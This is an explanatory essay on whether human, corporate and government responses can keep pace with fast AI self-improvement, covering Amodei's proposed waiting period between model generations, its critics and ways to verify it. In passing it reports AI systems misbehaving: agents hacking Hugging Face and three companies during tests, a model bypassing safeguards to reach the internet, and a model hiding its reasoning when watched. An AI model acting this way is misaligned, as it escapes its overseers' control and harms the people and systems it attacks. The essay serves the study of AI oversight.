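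Basir (2025), in *The Social Responsibility Stack*, suggests a more selective stop, in which an AI system hands a case to a person or a safe fallback when its uncertainty about that case passes a threshold, and continues with the rest. This works as long as people can handle the cases they receive. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a day and normally refers 1% of them, or 100. If something unfamiliar raises that to 20%, its reviewers face 2,000 cases in a day, just when careful review matters most. The fallback then has to be safe for as long as the cases wait, which may be weeks if the reviewers can handle only 100 a day.

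## Human and government response times, and proposed speed limits

After an automatic brake acts, people still have to decide what to do next, such as when to reconnect a faulty router. This can take from seconds to years, depending on who decides.

### From seconds to years

Researchers have measured some of the fastest human responses in cars that partly drive themselves. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies of drivers who had to take back control from the car. Drivers took 2.7 seconds on average, and the averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. At 30 metres a second, a car covers 81 metres in 2.7 seconds.

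Engineers need minutes or hours to find a fault. When Amazon's cloud services failed on the night of 19 October 2025, its engineers took 50 minutes to trace the errors to the system that turns names into network addresses, according to the company's summary. They had restored the addresses 2 hours and 37 minutes after the outage began, but by then it had caused a second problem. The software that manages Amazon's servers had so many connections to renew that they timed out before it could finish, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. The engineers had no written procedure for this. They fixed it by limiting incoming work and restarting machines, and services were back to normal about 14 hours after the outage began.

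Laws on AI incidents set reporting deadlines of a day or more. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

These deadlines run from when the developer learns of the incident, so they exclude the time taken to detect it. OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face intrusion two days after its first alert, which would have met a 72-hour deadline, but ten days after the intrusion began. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during a test in May, and Google did not disclose this until 18 September, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*.

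A reporting deadline also has little force until someone defines what people must report. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, but four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes.

New laws take years. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act on 21 April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and the Commission gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, on 2 August 2026. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, compares AI to the impatient hobbits in *The Lord of the Rings* and political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree who needs a full day to say hello to another tree.

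The time-budget formula shows how fast a harm each of these responses could keep up with. The last column assumes that the harm can grow tenfold before it becomes intolerable:

| Response | Time taken | Shortest doubling time it can match |
|---|---|---|
| Driver takes back control | 2.7 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| Amazon's engineers repair the first fault | 2.6 hours | 47 minutes |
| Incident report in New York | 72 hours | 22 hours |
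| Incident report in California | 15 days | 4.5 days |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to enforcement | 63 months | 19 months |

The two rows on incident reports understate government response times, because officials still have to act after they receive a report.

METR measures AI capability by the length of the software tasks that models can complete. Fist and Khan's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* uses a figure of seven months for that length to double, while Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down* reports about four months. Even at the slower rate, the length would grow about 500-fold in the time the EU spent on its law.

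Governments act much faster when they use powers they already have. In the summer of 2026, the US government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). It was also drawing up a framework for examining new models for up to thirty days before release. De Mooy complains that officials worked without published criteria or defined timelines. Most of the years-long delay in government responses comes from agreeing on new powers, so a legislature that wants a quick response must grant those powers before an emergency, much as an exchange sets its rules for trading halts in advance.

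### Reviewers who approve everything

Requiring a person to approve an automated system's decisions gives control only if that person notices the bad ones. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms that came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. The least experienced were right only 20% of the time when the suggestion was wrong.

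A hurried reviewer may not look at the case at all. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 payment requests flagged by software in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete.

Whether a human reviewer helps against a runaway loop depends on what they have to approve. Suppose a loop has a gain of 1.5 and a cycle time of 10 minutes, so the harm doubles every 17 minutes. If a reviewer has to approve each action and takes 10 minutes to do so, the cycle time rises to 20 minutes and the harm doubles every 34 minutes, even if they approve everything. To stop the growth, they would have to block at least a third of the actions.

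If someone instead has to approve the shutdown, the loop runs for another cycle during the same 10 minutes, and the harm grows by half. Unless stopping is itself dangerous, it makes sense to require approval for actions but not for shutdowns.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

If people can't respond much faster, they can try to slow the feedback loop. In the summer of 2026, employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, though they weren't yet asking for a slowdown. Their open letter, which thezvi reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, had 1,224 signatures.

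In September, Amodei (2026) went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. One of his reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was the attack on Hugging Face. It did little damage, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned and more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

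Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a slowdown made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. Models were then too weak to show the faults that matter now, and he compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models do show those faults, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan starts with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with the same kind of access as its employees, as bank supervisors sometimes do. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its training process and its finished models. On-site evaluators could shorten detection, which took most of the time in the Hugging Face case. Anthropic immediately committed to having them. Amodei then wants companies in democratic countries to agree,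 with their governments' help, to limit the pace of progress, and those governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

### A wait between generations

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. One of its five elements applies directly to the loop in which AI improves AI. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve future models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it.

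Anthropic is now trying a shorter delay. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make later models more capable. It may extend the period over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The model can still do safety and security work during the wait, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*.

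Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times reports that the delay helped the company move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. OpenAI had delayed a training run in September because one of its internal models had bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

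The waiting period slows the loop of AI automation by lengthening each cycle without changing the gain. This makes it more like a reactor's delayed neutrons than a control rod, which is what Amodei calls it. If a new generation takes 90 days and all progress depends on using the newest model, a 14-day wait makes the cycle 104 days and cuts the growth rate by 13%. A 90-day wait halves the growth rate.

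The same 14-day wait would matter more if the loop sped up. If AI cut the time for a generation to two weeks, the wait would halve the growth rate. A fixed wait also sets a minimum cycle time, which rules out growth that becomes infinite by a given date, at least for improvements subject to the wait.

### Does it buy enough time?

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks a 14-day wait for each generation of self-improving models is absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that Anthropic would lose control after six more generations, and that nothing advances during the waits. The six waits would then delay the loss of control by 84 days. He suspects that it would take fewer than six generations.

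By the same arithmetic, waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540 days, about what Amodei hopes for, if research stopped during each wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the delay with research continuing, using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. In the model, a 14-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are short because researchers keep working during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly less capable than the new one.

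Those delays depend on the AI Futures Project's assumptions, but the reason for them would apply in almost any model. In the project's model, each day of waiting adds two to three days of delay, with the number falling as the wait gets longer. A year's delay would therefore require waiting about six months or more.

Amodei presents the 14 days as an experiment and a small first step, without claiming that they are enough, and wants a law to require the longer wait of everyone. Häggström, who wants Anthropic to stop, replies that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever rivals do.

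Some proposals fall in between. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* starts with a mandatory temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use internally. It says the US government could impose such a pause with little setup time. It also suggests letting only AI systems trained at least nine months ago take part in AI research. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, puts the chance of disaster at 50% if companies proceed as fast as they can. He would pause progress in frontier algorithms until security and alignment are ready, as thezvi reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

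Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes that companies can build it safely, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi finds no explanation of why Amodei believes companies can build AI safely, or of how Anthropic would discover that it was wrong. This is the main disagreement, because if powerful AI can't yet be controlled, building it more slowly only postpones the loss of control unless people learn how to prevent it in the meantime.

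### Rivals and thieves

Each week that a company waits alone, its rivals can release something better and win its customers, investors and researchers, as 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) explains. In 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protection.

According to Parekh, Amodei says that the US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. If a 90-day wait delayed progress by a full 90 days, it would use up between a quarter and a half of the lead over China with each generation. Gould and Bostock's result suggests that the wait would delay progress by less than that, for the same reason that it would add less safety.

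Competition between American companies is an argument for a law that binds all of them. Such a law would not bind China, so Amodei also wants tighter controls on exports of advanced chips, to preserve the American lead that waiting would otherwise reduce. Those controls make the international part of his plan harder. China has voiced concern that American calls for a slowdown are a coordinated effort to stop it catching up, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026).

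Christiano thinks that if a company builds a very powerful system and then holds it back, there is a good chance someone will steal or leak it. A thief would not observe the waiting period. Postponing the training run, as Anthropic has also done, avoids this problem because there is no model to steal yet.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes letting training continue during the delay, because researchers would otherwise accumulate better algorithms that all take effect when training resumes. Blocking the next round of training would also give developers a reason to submit fewer versions of a model for testing.

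### Checking that a company waited

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that it had paused. Outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see training start. In October, the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. That is a good reason to believe the delay is real, but outsiders still cannot check the dates.

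The 14-day rule is harder still to check. Anthropic decides which work counts as improving capabilities and which as safety, and the two overlap. For example, a better method for catching a model's mistakes can also make the next model more capable. Tech Trenches points out that Amodei has not said whether anyone will log which jobs use the new model, and quotes his own warning that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

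As a partial technical solution, annawang proposes that a developer send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a model's exact weights, then wait a set number of days before using that version for anything except safety testing. The developer could not then swap in a different model or backdate the start of the wait. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early, for example to counter a model that is already doing damage.

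A hash proves which model the developer filed and when, but somebody would also have to inspect the records of what ran on the company's computers to confirm that the model was not run. Embedded evaluators could do that if they had access to those records. According to thezvi, the companies have let evaluators in but have not shown them everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets.

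### What slowing down would cost

Delay also causes deaths if better AI would have prevented them. Amodei feels this personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, warn that slowing AI should not be taken lightly, because AI might bring new cures and abundant robotic labour.

A common reply is that people have barely begun to use the AI they have. 80,000 Hours notes that companies could stop building more powerful models tomorrow and everyone could go on using today's. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* similarly argues that current capabilities could drive years of innovation and growth, given enough data centres. Fist and Khan add that if a slowdown proves necessary, the researchers and chips it frees could go towards applying AI in other fields and making later progress safer.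 These replies are convincing for benefits that today's models can deliver, but not for those that depend on better models, as some cures may.

The waiting period restricts a company less than a general slowdown would. Anthropic has promised only to keep the new model out of capabilities research, so it could still sell the model during the 14 days. Observer published the opposite proposal, to let development run at full speed and test models more thoroughly before release, as drug companies do with drugs. This would protect customers from an untested product, but it would not affect the research loop. It also would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during internal tests.

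### Would 14 or 90 days be enough?

Suppose people need the whole wait to find and fix a problem, while research with older models keeps raising the harm that AI could do. The table shows how much that harm would grow if it doubled every four months, like the faster estimate of task length, and how fast it would have to double to grow tenfold before they finished:

| Length of the response | Growth at one doubling every four months | Doubling time that gives tenfold growth |
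|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 8% | 4.2 days |
| 60 days | 41% | 18 days |
| 90 days | 67% | 27 days |

At that pace, people who could finish the work in 90 days would have time to spare. But task length measures capability, not harm, and harm may rise in jumps, for example when a model first becomes able to carry out a new kind of attack.

Finishing the work is the harder condition to meet in time. OpenAI needed about nine days to detect the Hugging Face intrusion and trace it to its own agents, so 14 days could be enough to catch a similar fault. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, which fits within 90 days but not 14. Its finding about Anthropic's mid-July models came sixteen weeks after those models, which is too late for either period.

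annawang suggests starting with a wait of 10 days and perhaps raising it to 90, because more capable models may have problems that appear only during long tasks or when many agents work together. Testers therefore need to run groups of agents for days at a time, fix the problems they find, and test again before the wait ends.

More time for testing is of little use if the tests no longer work. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI's Astra model detected that it was being tested about half the time, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Another three months of the same tests might well have led to the same result.

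Somebody also has to be able to act on a bad result. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises a proposed US framework in which a federal centre must evaluate each frontier model before release. The centre can't block a release, and if it misses its deadline, the developer may go ahead. Amodei's law would let testers block a model from being released or used internally. But under the rule Anthropic has adopted for itself, the wait ends after 14 days, even if testers find a serious fault on day 13, and Anthropic alone decides whether to hold the model back.
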